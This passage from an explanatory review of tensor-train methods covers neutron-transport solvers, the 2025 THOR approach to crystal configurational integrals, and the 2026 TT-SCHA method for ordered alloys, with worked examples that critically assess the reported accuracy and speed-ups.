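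To advance the flux, they adapted a method called TT-BUG (basis-update and Galerkin). It solves a small version of the time step at each core in turn. It then combines the old and new patterns, so that the rank can grow, and rounds the result. A further correction restores the balance of neutrons in each energy group.

One test used a flux built to be a simple product. Its final state took up 13 kilobytes instead of 35 terabytes, but this is a poor guide to savings on other problems. The simulated bursts of neutrons are more informative because position, direction and energy do not separate. With about half a billion unknowns, TT-BUG was 15 to 20 times as fast as AMEn at similar accuracy. For one burst, it took 14.3 seconds on one processor, while OpenSn, an established neutron code, took 716 seconds on 24. OpenSn therefore used about 1,200 times as much processor time, but the two programs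 divide space differently, and Adak and colleagues did not compare them at equal error.

They also prove how errors from individual steps add up if the size of each is known. For their version of TT-BUG, they could not prove how large those errors are for a given tolerance, so they checked the results against uncompressed calculations. All the tests used a single material in a cube, so the reactor problems of Ortega and colleagues remain unsolved.

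## 2025: THOR and the configurational integral of a crystal

In 2023 the group tested its integration method on functions with known integrals. Two years later it applied the same approach to the configurational integral of a crystal, which has three variables for every atom. Truong and colleagues posted the work as a preprint on 27 May 2025. *Physical Review Materials* published it on 27 August, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory announced it on 15 September under the name THOR AI. The preprint does not use the name THOR, and Alexandrov and Petsev (2026) call the method "direct TT-cross" in *TT-SCHA for Thermodynamics of Binary Alloys*.

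Dimiter Petsev, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of New Mexico and one of the authors, had the idea of using this integral as a test problem. According to the university's version of the Los Alamos National Laboratory announcement, the idea occurred to him when Boian Alexandrov described the group's methods.

### One integral, many properties

The atoms in a crystal vibrate around their lattice positions, so the crystal passes through many arrangements. An interatomic potential U gives the energy of each one. At temperature T, the relative weight of an arrangement is its Boltzmann factor, exp(−U/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts. Raising the energy by that much divides the weight by about 2.7, and raising it by ten times as much divides the weight by about 22,000.

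The configurational integral, Z, adds up the weights of all arrangements:

Z = ∫ exp(−U(q)/kT) dq

Here q stands for the 3N coordinates of the N atoms. Z is part of a larger quantity, the partition function Q, which also accounts for the speeds of the atoms:

Q = Z / (N! Λ³ᴺ)

Λ is a length that depends only on the temperature and the mass of the atoms. The factor N! is needed because exchanging identical atoms does not produce a new arrangement. In a crystal, N atoms can occupy N lattice sites in N! ways, and the Boltzmann factor has an identical peak for each. It is therefore enough to integrate over one peak and leave out the N!. This works only if the atoms stay near their sites, so it does not apply to liquids.

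The energy follows from the way Z changes with temperature. With β = 1/kT, differentiating exp(−βU) with respect to β brings down a factor of −U, so

−∂ln Z/∂β = ∫ U exp(−βU) dq / ∫ exp(−βU) dq

The right side is the average potential energy, with each arrangement weighted by its Boltzmann factor. Adding the average kinetic energy gives the internal energy:

E = 3NkT/2 − ∂ln Z/∂β

The free energy is F = −kT ln Q, and the pressure is the rate at which F falls as the volume V grows at a fixed temperature. Neither N! nor Λ depends on the volume, which leaves

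P = kT ∂ln Z/∂V

For example, a single coordinate x on a spring, with energy U₀ + ax²/2, has the configurational integral exp(−U₀/kT) × √(2πkT/a). Its average potential energy is then U₀ + kT/2, however stiff the spring is. Each such coordinate has the same average thermal energy, which physicists call equipartition.

The pressure does depend on the spring:

P = −dU₀/dV − (kT/2a) da/dV

The first term is the static pressure from squeezing atoms at rest, and the second is the thermal pressure from their vibration. The thermal pressure is usually positive because the springs weaken as a crystal expands. If a falls by 4% when the volume grows by 1%, the thermal pressure is about 2kT/V for each coordinate.

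Truong and colleagues calculated the derivatives numerically. They evaluated ln Z at two slightly different temperatures or volumes and reduced the temperature or volume difference until the energy and pressure converged.

### What simulations do instead

Molecular dynamics (MD) simulates the motion of the atoms instead of calculating Z. It starts from a set of positions and velocities, calculates the force on every atom from the interatomic potential, and moves the atoms forward by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). It then repeats the calculation from the new positions. A thermostat, an extra term in the equations of motion, keeps the average temperature at the chosen value. In a long enough run, the atoms visit arrangements in proportion to their Boltzmann factors, so the average of U along the run approximates the average potential energy. The pressure is also an average, calculated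 from the forces and speeds of the atoms. A single run at each temperature and volume gives both, with a random error inversely proportional to the square root of the run's length.

The free energy is harder to obtain because it depends on the total weight of all arrangements, and a simulation only samples arrangements in proportion to their weights. Similarly, a survey can estimate a city's average income without measuring its population.

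Researchers usually get around this with thermodynamic integration. They start from a reference crystal whose free energy they can calculate exactly, for instance one in which an independent spring ties each atom to its site. They then turn the reference into the real crystal in steps, using the mixed potential

U(λ) = (1 − λ)U_ref + λU

and letting λ run from 0 to 1. The derivative of the free energy with respect to λ is the average of U − U_ref in a simulation with the mixed potential. Integrating this average over λ gives the difference in free energy between the real crystal and the reference.

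Suppose the reference is one coordinate on a spring of stiffness 1, and the real system has a spring of stiffness 2. The average of U − U_ref is kT/(2(1 + λ)), which is 0.5kT at λ = 0, 0.333kT at λ = 0.5 and 0.25kT at λ = 1. Simpson's rule gives 0.3472kT from these three values, and the exact answer is 0.3466kT. A formula gives the averages in this example, but for a real crystal each one requires its own simulation and has its own random error. Alexandrov and Petsev used ten values of λ for each of their reference free energies.

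### From 768 dimensions to one

A crystal of 256 atoms has 768 coordinates. A grid with 100 points per coordinate has 10¹⁵³⁶ points, and nearly all the weight is in a narrow peak that ordinary TT-cross can miss. But the position of the peak is known in advance, because the perfect lattice is the lowest-energy arrangement. Truong and colleagues therefore centered the range of each coordinate on the atom's lattice position, which puts the peak at the center of the grid.

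Other points on the grid have the same weight as the center. If every index increases by one, every atom moves by the same amount in x, y and z, so the distances between atoms stay the same, and so does the energy. The entries on the tensor's super-diagonal, F(1, 1, …, 1), F(2, 2, …, 2) and so on, are therefore all equal to the maximum, which Truong and colleagues call f̄.

At rank 1, the cross approximation of a matrix uses one row and one column:

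A(i, j) ≈ A(i, j₀) A(i₀, j) / A(i₀, j₀)

The block where they cross is a single entry, so the block with the largest determinant is simply the largest entry. Truong and colleagues chose the center of the grid and applied the formula at each link of the chain. This gives

F(i₁, i₂, …) ≈ f̄ × [f₁(i₁)/f̄] × [f₂(i₂)/f̄] × …

with one bracket for each of the 3N coordinates. Here f₁(i₁) is the Boltzmann factor when the first coordinate is at grid point i₁ and all the others stay at their lattice positions. Each bracket depends on one coordinate, so the integral is a product of one-dimensional integrals:

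Z ≈ f̄ J₁ J₂ … J₃ₙ, where J₁ = the sum over i of w(i) f₁(i)/f̄

and w(i) is the weight of the grid point.

The physical meaning is clearer in terms of energy. Let ΔU₁(x) be the energy needed to move the first coordinate by x while everything else stays put. Then f₁/f̄ equals exp(−ΔU₁/kT), and the rank-1 formula amounts to replacing the real potential with

U₀ + ΔU₁(x₁) + ΔU₂(x₂) + …

In this approximation, each atom moves as if its neighbors were always at rest.

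Symmetry simplifies the formula further. In a perfect crystal of identical atoms, every atom has the same surroundings, so only the three integrals for one atom's x, y and z are needed. In the face-centered cubic, body-centered cubic and diamond structures, these three are also equal:

ln Z ≈ −U₀/kT + 3N ln J

With 100 grid points, the calculation needs 100 energies. The program moves one atom along one axis, records the energy at each position and computes a weighted sum. The energies do not depend on temperature, so the program can reuse the same 100 values at every temperature for a given volume.

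The researchers know the only pivot in advance and compute the rest with a formula, so the calculation uses little of TT-cross and is fast.

It also needs little special software. Truong and colleagues constructed the crystals with the Atomic Simulation Environment and calculated the energies with LAMMPS, both standard programs. The preprint links to only one code repository, TT-Toolbox, Oseledets's general library for tensor trains. In its announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory states that the THOR Project is available on GitHub, but does not describe the contents or specify whether they include the crystal calculations.

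### What rank 1 leaves out

Atoms in a real crystal push and pull on one another. The simplest example has two coordinates, x and y, on neighboring atoms:

U = a(x² + y²)/2 − bxy

The term −bxy lowers the energy when both atoms move in the same direction. If y stays at zero, moving x by one unit raises the energy by a/2. If y adjusts to minimize the energy, the increase is (a/2)(1 − b²/a²), which is a quarter less when b/a = 0.5.

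The true integral is 2πkT/√(a² − b²). The rank-1 formula uses the energy only along the two axes, where bxy is zero, and gives 2πkT/a. This is √(1 − b²/a²) times the true value, or 0.866 times for b/a = 0.5. The free energy is −kT times the logarithm of the integral, apart from terms that are the same in both cases, so the rank-1 free energy is 0.144kT too high for this b/a.

The internal energy is nevertheless exact. Both integrals are proportional to T, so they differ only by a constant factor, and differentiating ln Z with respect to β removes that factor. The average potential energy is kT in both cases, as equipartition requires.

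The rank-1 thermal pressure is exact only if b/a does not change with volume. Suppose that when the volume grows by 1%, a falls by 4% and b/a rises from 0.50 to 0.51. The true ln Z then rises by 0.0476, but the rank-1 value rises by only 0.0408, so the rank-1 thermal pressure is 14% too low.

The rank-1 error in free energy grows with the number of atoms in the crystal. Consider a long chain of atoms joined by identical springs of stiffness κ. Moving one atom while its neighbors stay at rest stretches one spring and compresses another, so rank 1 gives each atom a stiffness of 2κ. The true integral is the same as if each atom had a stiffness of κ. Rank 1 therefore overestimates the free energy by ½ ln 2, or 0.35, times kT for every atom. But when stretching the chain changes κ, both stiffnesses change in proportion, so rank 1 still gives the exact energy and pressure. A calculation can therefore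 get the energy and pressure right while having a large error in the integral.

Physicists have long used similar approximations. Albert Einstein's 1907 model of a solid treats every atom as an independent oscillator on a spring. Cell theory, which John Lennard-Jones and A. F. Devonshire developed in the 1930s, replaces the spring with the actual energy of an atom moving in a cage of fixed neighbors. Rank 1 is close to cell theory, but simplifies it further by treating the three directions separately instead of integrating over them together.

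The quasi-harmonic approximation instead keeps the interactions between atoms but assumes that the energy is a quadratic function of their displacements. The crystal then vibrates in independent patterns called normal modes. In the two-coordinate example, these are x and y moving together, with stiffness a − b, and moving in opposite directions, with stiffness a + b. Multiplying their two integrals gives the exact answer, 2πkT/√((a − b)(a + b)). "Quasi" means that the calculation is repeated at each volume with new stiffnesses.

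| Method | Do neighbors move? | Energy of a moving atom | Share of the true integral in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein model | No | Quadratic | 0.866 |
| Cell theory | No | Actual energy in all directions | 0.866 |
| Rank-1 tensor train | No | Actual energy along each axis | 0.866 |
| Quasi-harmonic | Yes | Quadratic | 1 |

The example is purely quadratic, which favors the quasi-harmonic method. In a hot crystal, the atoms move far enough for the energy to depart from a quadratic curve, and a rank-1 approximation can capture part of that departure. The material and the temperature determine which error is larger. Truong and colleagues did not compare their method with any of the other three.

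### A second pivot

The rank-2 version uses two points on the super-diagonal as pivots: the perfect lattice and the same lattice with every coordinate shifted by a distance δ. At each link of the chain, these pivots define a two-by-two block. Its diagonal entries are the Boltzmann factors of the two intact crystals, both equal to f̄. The off-diagonal entries are smaller because they are the Boltzmann factors of distorted crystals, in which only the coordinates on one side of the link are shifted.

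For two atoms on a line joined by a spring, the pivots are (0, 0) and (δ, δ), and the mixed arrangements are (0, δ) and (δ, 0). If the distortion raises the energy by 4kT and f̄ is 1, the mixed entries are both 0.018 and the determinant is 0.9997, close to its maximum of 1. Truong and colleagues use this argument to justify their choice of pivots for a sharply peaked function.

They then build each core from four curves. Along each curve, one coordinate varies. The coordinates before it are all fixed at one of the two pivots, and the coordinates after it are all fixed at either the same pivot or the other one. The inverses of the two-by-two blocks connect the cores. For higher ranks, they use more points on the super-diagonal in the same way.

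The argument about the determinant has a weakness. If the mixed entries were exactly zero, the rank-2 train would be the sum of two rank-1 peaks with equal integrals, one around each pivot, and Z would double. This would raise ln Z for the entire crystal by 0.69 at every temperature and volume, so the energy and pressure would not change. The second pivot would add another position of the whole crystal, but no new way for the atoms to vibrate. Rank 2 can therefore improve the energy and pressure only if the mixed entries are not negligible, and their size depends on δ, which the preprint does not specify.

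Truong and colleagues also state that in a cubic crystal of identical atoms, all the inner cores and all the connecting blocks are the same. This can only be approximately true for the mixed entries, because shifting a single atom does not take the same energy as shifting half the crystal. The formula alone does not establish that rank 2 accounts for how atoms move together, so the evidence for that has to come from the tests.

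### Copper and argon

Truong and colleagues tested the method on three materials, each with a different kind of interatomic potential:

| | Copper | Argon | Tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | Tight-binding (SMATB) | Neural network (HIP-NN) | Modified embedded-atom method (MEAM) |
| Quantity compared | Energy and pressure | Energy and pressure | Boundary between two crystal structures |
| Reference | MD | MD | MD with thermodynamic integration |
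| Length of each simulation | 4 picoseconds | 4 picoseconds | 60 picoseconds |
| Rank needed | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The copper and argon simulations used a block of 4 × 4 × 4 face-centered cubic unit cells with four atoms each, or 256 atoms in all. Periodic boundaries removed the surface by treating the block as if copies of it surrounded it on all sides. Each run had 20,000 steps of 0.2 femtoseconds, for a total of 4 picoseconds. That is short, fewer than 30 periods of copper's fastest vibrations, so the reference values themselves have some random error.

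For copper, the team used densities of 8.94, 9.21 and 9.49 grams per cubic centimeter, the first of which is close to the metal's normal density. The rank 1 and rank 2 results both agreed very well with the simulations in energy and pressure.

The agreement in energy is weak evidence that the integral is accurate. The static energy U₀ is exact at any rank because it is calculated directly from the potential, and equipartition determines most of the remaining energy. The Einstein model would agree nearly as well. Alexandrov and Petsev make the same point about the method in 2026, writing that the energy "hardly depends on the coupling between modes".

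The pressure is a better test, but at high density most of it is static pressure, which is also exact. By a rough estimate, copper at room temperature and the highest of the three densities has a pressure of about 10 gigapascals, of which only about 2 are thermal. A 14% error in the thermal part would change the total by only 3%, which would be hard to see on a graph of total pressure. Comparing the thermal pressure alone would have been more informative.

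Argon was more difficult. The team's neural network had learned the energy from 425 quantum-mechanical calculations on small groups of argon atoms. To choose the groups, the researchers ran 20 rounds of simulations with eight networks at once, stopping each one when the networks' force predictions differed too much, because disagreement indicates an arrangement the networks have not yet learned. The argon crystals had densities from 3.23 to 3.48 grams per cubic centimeter, almost twice the density of solid argon at ordinary pressure.

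Rank 2 was consistently closer to the simulations than rank 1, and Truong and colleagues conclude that this potential requires rank 2. They connect this with the network's energy not being a sum over pairs of atoms. But the potentials for copper and tin are not sums over pairs either, and rank 1 was enough for those. Pairwise forces can also couple the motion of neighboring atoms, as the chain of springs shows. The argon result is evidence that the second pivot can help, but why it does is still unclear.

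### The boundary between two forms of tin

Tin has two common crystal structures. Gray tin (α) has the diamond structure and is stable in the cold. White tin (β), the familiar metal, has a tetragonal structure and is stable above about 13 °C at ordinary pressure. At any given pressure and temperature, the stable form is the one with the lower Gibbs free energy. Truong and colleagues calculated this for each atom as

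G = (−kT ln Z + PV)/N

The atoms' speeds contribute the same amount to the free energy of both forms, so this contribution can be left out. The boundary between the forms is the set of pressures and temperatures at which their values of G are equal.

To compute the reference boundary between the two forms, the team used Calphy, a program that automates thermodynamic integration. They simulated both forms at pressures from 0 to 2 gigapascals in increments of 0.05, for a total of 82 temperature sweeps between 100 and 600 kelvin. Each sweep ran for 50,000 steps of one femtosecond, after 10,000 steps to let the crystal settle. The team then applied the rank-1 method every 25 kelvin, and the resulting boundary closely followed the one from the simulations.

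This is the most demanding of the three tests because it depends on the free energy itself, not just its derivatives. Rank 1 overestimates the free energy of both forms if their vibrations are roughly quadratic, so the boundary is right only if the overestimates are nearly equal or other errors compensate. In real tin, the entropies of the two forms differ by about 0.9k per atom, so an error of 0.1k in that difference would move the transition by roughly a tenth of its absolute temperature, about 30 kelvin.

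There is no obvious reason for the overestimates to be equal, because an atom has four near neighbors in gray tin and more in white tin. The good result may therefore be specific to this potential. The team did not calculate the omitted term for each form. A quasi-harmonic calculation with the same potential could estimate it.

All three tests compare THOR's results with simulations that use the same potential, not with experiments. This is the right comparison for judging an integration method, because any difference comes from the method or from the simulation's random error. But agreement does not show that either calculation describes the real material correctly. Both also treat atoms as classical particles, which is inaccurate at low temperatures. At 100 kelvin, the measured heat capacity of copper is about a third lower than the classical value.

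### Five core hours against 2,560

For the tin boundary, Truong and colleagues report about 5 core hours for the tensor method and 2,560 for the simulations, a standard method for the same task. This ratio of 512 is the preprint's only comparison of computing times, and it is consistent with the laboratory's figure of "more than 400 times faster."

The abstract's claim of results "within seconds" probably refers to a single pressure and temperature. If the team used the same 41 pressures as in the simulations, its grid had 1,722 combinations of pressure, temperature and structure, so 5 core hours comes to about 10 seconds per combination.

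The tensor method also relied on some MD. The team simulated each structure at fixed volume to obtain the starting configurations of tin at each pressure. The preprint does not specify whether the 5 core hours include these simulations.

Simulating copper already takes little computing time. A potential of this kind typically takes a few microseconds per atom per time step on one core, so a run with 256 atoms and 20,000 steps should take well under a minute, and it gives both the energy and the pressure. The tensor method is much more useful when the free energy is needed, because simulation then requires a series of runs.

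Even among methods for calculating free energies, thermodynamic integration is one of the most computationally demanding. The quasi-harmonic method needs only the forces after a few small displacements and the eigenvalues of a matrix, which is 768 by 768 for a 256-atom crystal. An ordinary computer can find those eigenvalues in less than a second, and calculating the whole boundary for tin would probably take minutes. Researchers can also use MD with less computation. Once they know one point on a boundary, they can calculate its slope there from the differences in energy and volume between the two forms, then follow the boundary step by step without repeating the thermodynamic integration.

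Truong and colleagues timed neither of these alternatives. Their comparison therefore shows that the method is much faster than a general, rigorous technique, but not that it is faster than equally limited approximations. The quasi-harmonic method is the most important omission, because it takes similarly little compute and includes the interactions that rank 1 leaves out.

### Later assessments

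In the university's version of the Los Alamos National Laboratory announcement, Petsev describes tensor networks as a new standard "against which other approaches can be benchmarked". A benchmark needs a known or controllable error. Tensor trains can provide this when researchers can raise the rank until the answer stops changing. In the 2025 study, however, the team used MD as the benchmark to judge whether rank 1 or rank 2 was sufficient.

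Other researchers are also trying to calculate such integrals without random sampling. In *The Integral Decimation Method for Quantum Dynamics and Statistical Mechanics*, Grimm, Staat and Eaves break the integrand into a product of matrix-valued functions, a continuous relative of the tensor train. They present it as a general method for quantum dynamics and statistical mechanics, and do not assess the Los Alamos results.

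The most detailed reassessment is by Alexandrov and Petsev, two of the original authors. They still describe the Boltzmann factor of copper, argon and tin as having rank one or two, which can only be an approximation for atoms that interact. In the two-coordinate example with b/a = 0.5, the factor exp(bxy/kT) has infinite rank, and even the best rank-1 approximation of the whole Boltzmann factor has a relative error of 27%. But Alexandrov and Petsev agree that the pressure, unlike the energy, depends on how the vibrations affect one another, and they report that the 2025 method does not calculate the pressure reliably for ordered alloys.

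## 2026: Ordered alloys and the limits of the 2025 method

Truong and colleagues designed the 2025 method for crystals of identical atoms. An ordered alloy contains two elements arranged in a regular pattern, and the atoms of each element vibrate differently. In November 2026, Alexandrov and Petsev tested the direct method on two such alloys, nickel aluminide (NiAl) and titanium aluminide (TiAl). They could not rely on it for the pressure, so they developed a replacement in which tensor trains have a much smaller role.

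The 2026 paper lists the University of New Mexico as both authors' affiliation and states that the work received no funding. It also acknowledges help from Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic. The 2025 paper by Truong and colleagues lists Boian Alexandrov at Los Alamos and acknowledges the laboratory's internal research program.

### Energy and pressure at rank 1

In NiAl, each atom sits at the center of a cube with eight atoms of the other element at the corners. TiAl consists of alternating layers of titanium and aluminum. In their pressure tests, Alexandrov and Petsev fixed the volume of each crystal at the value where atoms at rest exert no pressure, so all the pressure came from vibration. This test is stricter than the one for copper, where much of the pressure was static.

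At rank 1, between 100 and 800 kelvin, the calculated energy was within 1 meV per atom of the simulated value for NiAl and within 3 meV per atom for TiAl. The calculated pressure was 1 to 2% too high for TiAl. For NiAl, it was 6 to 7% too low when the coordinates were the displacements of single atoms along x, y and z, as in 2025, and 14 to 16% too high when they were the crystal's normal modes.

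Alexandrov and Petsev prove a formula that helps explain why the energy is so much better than the pressure. If the energy is quadratic, the configurational integral of NiAl is exactly

Z = exp(−U₀/kT) × Z_A × Z_B / √det(1 − M)

Z_A is the integral over the nickel atoms with the aluminum atoms at rest, Z_B is the reverse, and the matrix M describes the coupling between the two. In the earlier example of two coupled coordinates, M is the single number b²/a², and the last factor is exactly what the rank-1 formula leaves out. As in that example, the omission can change the pressure but not the energy. In NiAl at 100 kelvin, the factor contributes 0.095 gigapascals, about 14% of the total pressure. The rank-1 error with atomic displacements is only about half as large, so other errors must partly cancel the omission.

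Normal modes already include all the quadratic coupling, so their error must have another cause. Suppose the energy of two modes contains a small term cx²y². This term raises the stiffness of x by 2cy², so the stiffness depends on how strongly y vibrates. The rank-1 formula varies x only with y fixed at zero, where the term vanishes. Such terms have little effect on the energy, but they change with volume and so affect the pressure.

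### Why a higher rank did not reliably help

A tensor train can represent coupling if its rank is high enough, but the number of couplings makes this difficult. A 54-atom cell has 159 vibrational modes and 12,561 pairs of modes, and nearly every pair has a weak coupling of this kind. The energy is a sum of these terms, so the Boltzmann factor is a product of one factor per term, and the ranks of the factors can multiply, as in the earlier example with 50 separated pairs. Because each coupling is weak, a low-rank train can still be a fair approximation, but its many small omissions add up.

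Alexandrov and Petsev tried higher ranks on the 54-atom NiAl cell at 300 kelvin. The error in the pressure fell from 11.5% at rank 1 to 2.0% at rank 6 in normal-mode coordinates, with pivots chosen by the program. There were two problems with this apparent convergence.

One problem was that TT-cross must invert a pivot block at each link, and weak coupling makes the block's rows almost proportional. For example, the block with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.811) has a determinant of 0.001. Changing 0.811 to 0.810 makes the determinant zero, so the block has no inverse. At rank 6, the condition number, an upper bound on how much the inverse can magnify a relative error, had reached 500,000.

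The other problem was that the pressure comes from a small difference in ln Z between neighboring volumes. When the program kept the same pivots at every volume, many of the errors canceled, but the pressure was still 2% too high. When it chose new pivots at each volume, the pressure varied by 4 to 15% between runs with different random starts. With atomic displacements as coordinates, the calculation diverged at every rank. Another version, with pivots fixed at typical thermal displacements, gave pressures from −3.9 to 7.6 gigapascals at ranks 2 to 8, while molecular dynamics (MD) gave 1.96.

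The hope in the 2025 paper was that further analysis of the Boltzmann factor's symmetries would extend the method beyond crystals of identical atoms. Alexandrov and Petsev instead stopped representing the whole Boltzmann factor as a tensor train.

### A crystal of self-consistent springs

Their replacement starts from the self-consistent harmonic approximation (SCHA), which physicists have used in various forms since the 1950s. It replaces the real potential U with a network of coupled springs, U_s, whose free energy F_s has an exact formula. For any choice of springs, the true free energy F satisfies

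F ≤ F_s + ⟨U − U_s⟩

The angle brackets denote an average over the motion of the spring crystal. The right side is never below the true value, so the best springs are those that minimize it. At the minimum, the stiffness of the springs equals the curvature of the real potential, averaged over the motion those springs allow. The quasi-harmonic approximation instead uses the curvature at the lattice positions.

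Since the stiffness determines the motion and the motion determines the stiffness, the program has to iterate. Take a single coordinate with the energy x²/2 + cx⁴. Its curvature is 1 + 12cx². On a spring of stiffness φ, the average of x² is kT/φ, so the condition is

φ = 1 + 12ckT/φ

If 12ckT is 0.11, starting from φ = 1 gives 1.11, then 1.0991, then 1.1001, and the values converge to 1.1. Each step reduces the error by a factor of about 11. By coincidence, Alexandrov and Petsev measured nearly the same factor for NiAl.

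In NiAl at 800 kelvin, the average stiffness is 3.6% higher than for atoms at rest, but the four softest modes are 45% stiffer. A method that uses only the curvature at the lattice positions would miss this change.

### Correcting the springs

A spring resists stretching and compression equally, but real bonds do not, so the free energy needs corrections. The largest is the "bubble" term:

F_b = −(kT/12) × the sum over all k, l and m of X(k, l, m)²

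X contains the third derivatives of U/kT, averaged over the motion of the springs, with each coordinate measured in units of its typical thermal displacement. These derivatives describe the asymmetry that springs lack. The bubble term is roughly proportional to T².

Three further terms grow roughly as T³. One depends on the fourth derivatives, one on the third derivatives alone, and one on both. Individual terms can be much larger in magnitude than their sum. For a 108-atom cell of TiAl at 800 kelvin, they are −23.9, −58.6 and +62.8 meV, which add up to −19.7 meV. Leaving out one term could therefore cause a larger error than leaving out all three.

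To obtain the pressure, the program repeats the calculation at volumes 1% larger and 1% smaller and compares the free energies. The effect of each correction is clear in the pressure at 800 kelvin, here compared with MD of 1,024 atoms:

| Terms included | Error for NiAl | Error for TiAl |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent springs | −4.02% | −4.44% |
| Springs and bubble | −0.77% | −0.40% |
| Springs, bubble and the three T³ terms | −0.21% | +0.15% |

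For TiAl, the springs alone do worse than the direct method at rank 1, but the new approach lets one calculate the corrections separately and check whether they shrink.

### Averages over one atom and its neighbors

All these quantities are averages of derivatives of the potential. Many current versions of SCHA estimate such averages from random samples. Alexandrov and Petsev calculate them by numerical integration and call their method TT-SCHA.

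They use embedded-atom potentials, which have a convenient form:

U = (sum of pair energies) + (sum over all atoms of F(ρ))

Here ρ is the electron density that an atom's neighbors produce at its position, and F(ρ) is the energy of placing the atom in that density. (This F is not the free energy.)

The energy of a pair of atoms depends only on their relative displacement, which takes three numbers to describe. With 24 points per direction, the average energy is a sum over 13,824 points, so no compression is necessary. Most pairs in a perfect crystal are copies of one another, so NiAl has only 336 distinct pairs to integrate and TiAl has 268, regardless of the crystal's size.

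The embedding energy F(ρ) is harder because it depends on all the neighbors at once. But ρ itself is a sum of contributions from single neighbors, so the part of F that is linear in ρ can be added to the pair energies, leaving only a small remainder. For example, if F were −√ρ and the average density were 1, a density of 1.1 would give an energy of −1.0488. The linear part gives −1.05, so the remainder is 0.0012.

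TT-cross compresses this remainder. For NiAl, the remainder depends on the relative displacements of 168 neighbors, or 504 coordinates, so a full grid would still be impossibly large. The rank can stay low because, in suitable coordinates, ρ is close to a sum of single-variable functions. A polynomial of degree p in such a sum has rank at most p + 1. Alexandrov and Petsev limit the rank to 6 for the remainder and 10 for its change with volume.

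The program then computes the averages from the cores, as in the group's earlier integration method. Averages of derivatives need only different weights. If a coordinate ξ has a standard normal distribution, the average of the second derivative of a function f equals the average of (ξ² − 1)f. For f = ξ², both averages are 2. The program can therefore compute the average curvature from the train's values without differentiating the potential twice.

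The tensor trains represent the remainder for one nickel atom and one aluminum atom, not the Boltzmann factor of the crystal. In a test on NiAl at 300 kelvin, the remainder supplied about 0.7% of the pressure. Leaving it out at 600 to 1,000 kelvin changed the pressure by up to 120 megapascals in NiAl and 53 megapascals in TiAl, too much to ignore at the target accuracy. But estimating the same averages by random sampling gave pressures within 0.15% of the tensor-train values in all but one case, so the improvement over the direct method comes mainly from SCHA and its corrections. The tensor trains remove most of the random noise.

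The size of the crystal affects the calculation only through the motion of the springs, which the program calculates with a Fourier transform. Finding the self-consistent springs takes about 70 seconds on one core, whether the crystal has 250 atoms or 65,536. Integrals over all possible wavelengths then give the corrections for an infinite crystal.

### The test against 65,536 atoms

For the main comparison, Alexandrov and Petsev simulated 65,536 atoms of each alloy between 600 and 1,000 kelvin. They found the free energy at 600 kelvin by thermodynamic integration, then used the simulated energies to extend it to higher temperatures. The TT-SCHA values are averages of three runs with different starting pivots.

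| | NiAl | TiAl |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in free energy, per atom | 0.13 meV | 0.13 meV |
| Largest difference in energy, per atom | 0.23 meV | 0.14 meV |
| Largest difference in entropy, per atom | 0.0012k | 0.0021k |
| Largest difference in pressure | 20 MPa | 6 MPa |
| Core-seconds for the simulations | 463,000 | 411,000 |
| Core-seconds for one TT-SCHA run | 1,110 | 830 |
| Ratio for one run | 420 | 500 |
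| Ratio for the three runs averaged | 140 | 165 |

The free energies agree very well. By comparison, the rank-1 error for the simple chain of springs described earlier would be 18 meV per atom at 600 kelvin.

The small remaining difference is systematic. TT-SCHA gives a free energy 0.11 to 0.13 meV lower than the simulations at every temperature and for both alloys, while the simulations' statistical error at 600 kelvin is 0.004 meV. Without the three T³ terms, the agreement would have been better at 600 kelvin, at about 0.01 meV, but much worse at 1,000 kelvin.

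The reference may be partly responsible for the offset. In a separate test on 128 atoms of NiAl at 800 kelvin, two simulation methods disagreed by about 0.12 meV per atom. Alexandrov and Petsev tested both on a crystal of perfect springs, for which they knew the exact answer. They traced the disagreement to a thermostat setting that subtracted the same random force from every atom regardless of its mass, which made the free energy too high. With the setting corrected, the two methods agreed, and TT-SCHA was within 0.03 meV per atom of them. The 65,536-atom simulations may have a similar bias, which would explain most of the offset for NiAl.

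The pressure is less accurate for NiAl than for TiAl. The difference grows from 5 megapascals at 600 kelvin to 20 megapascals, or 0.8% of the pressure, at 1,000 kelvin. Including a rough estimate of the next terms in the expansion reduces it to between 2 and 8 megapascals, but the authors do not consider the cause established.

They also compared their results for TiAl with published calculations that used the same potential. Between 400 and 1,000 kelvin, TT-SCHA gives a linear expansion of 1.04%, Monte Carlo sampling 1.05%, and the quasi-harmonic approximation 1.18%. At 800 kelvin, all three agree to within 0.01 percentage points, which suggests that the extra corrections matter mainly at high temperatures.

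### What the speed-up depends on

The factors of 420 and 500 depend on the size of the reference simulations. With 65,536 atoms, the statistical error in the simulated free energy was about 30 times smaller than the difference between the simulated and TT-SCHA values, so a simulation using much less compute could have given a similarly useful answer.

Alexandrov and Petsev report such a comparison for the 128-atom cell of NiAl. Thermodynamic integration with MD took about 0.5 core-hours to reach an error of 3 meV for the cell, or 0.02 meV per atom. An early version of the tensor-train program took about 0.3 core-hours, and they conclude that the difference does not amount to a speed advantage. The later version needs about 220 core-seconds per temperature, including the pressure, so by this measure it would be about eight times as fast as MD.

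MD takes less computation than TT-SCHA when only the pressure is needed. At 800 kelvin, an MD simulation of 1,024 NiAl atoms took 130 core-seconds and TT-SCHA took 260, and the two pressures differed by 0.2%. As in the 2025 study, TT-SCHA's advantage is in computing the free energy.

### What is proved and what is not

Alexandrov and Petsev prove that the energy separates exactly into pair energies and remainders, that the averages follow exactly from a given train's cores, and that the number of different integrals does not grow with the size of the crystal. They also prove a bound on the error of the springs. If each iteration multiplies the error by at most L, where L is less than 1, the final error is at most the error of a single evaluation divided by 1 − L.

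They measured L as about 0.09, which makes this factor about 1.1, but they have no proof that L is below 1. They also checked only numerically that the remainder has low rank. Raising the limit from 6 to 12 changed the free energy by at most 0.012 meV per atom and the pressure by at most 4.5 megapascals.

There is also no proof that the series of temperature corrections converges. The series is asymptotic, so adding more terms can eventually make the result worse. As a practical check, the paper compares the T³ terms with the bubble term. The ratio rises from 0.08 to 0.13 for NiAl between 600 and 1,000 kelvin, and from 0.06 to 0.09 for TiAl. The paper's claims are limited to conditions where this ratio is small.

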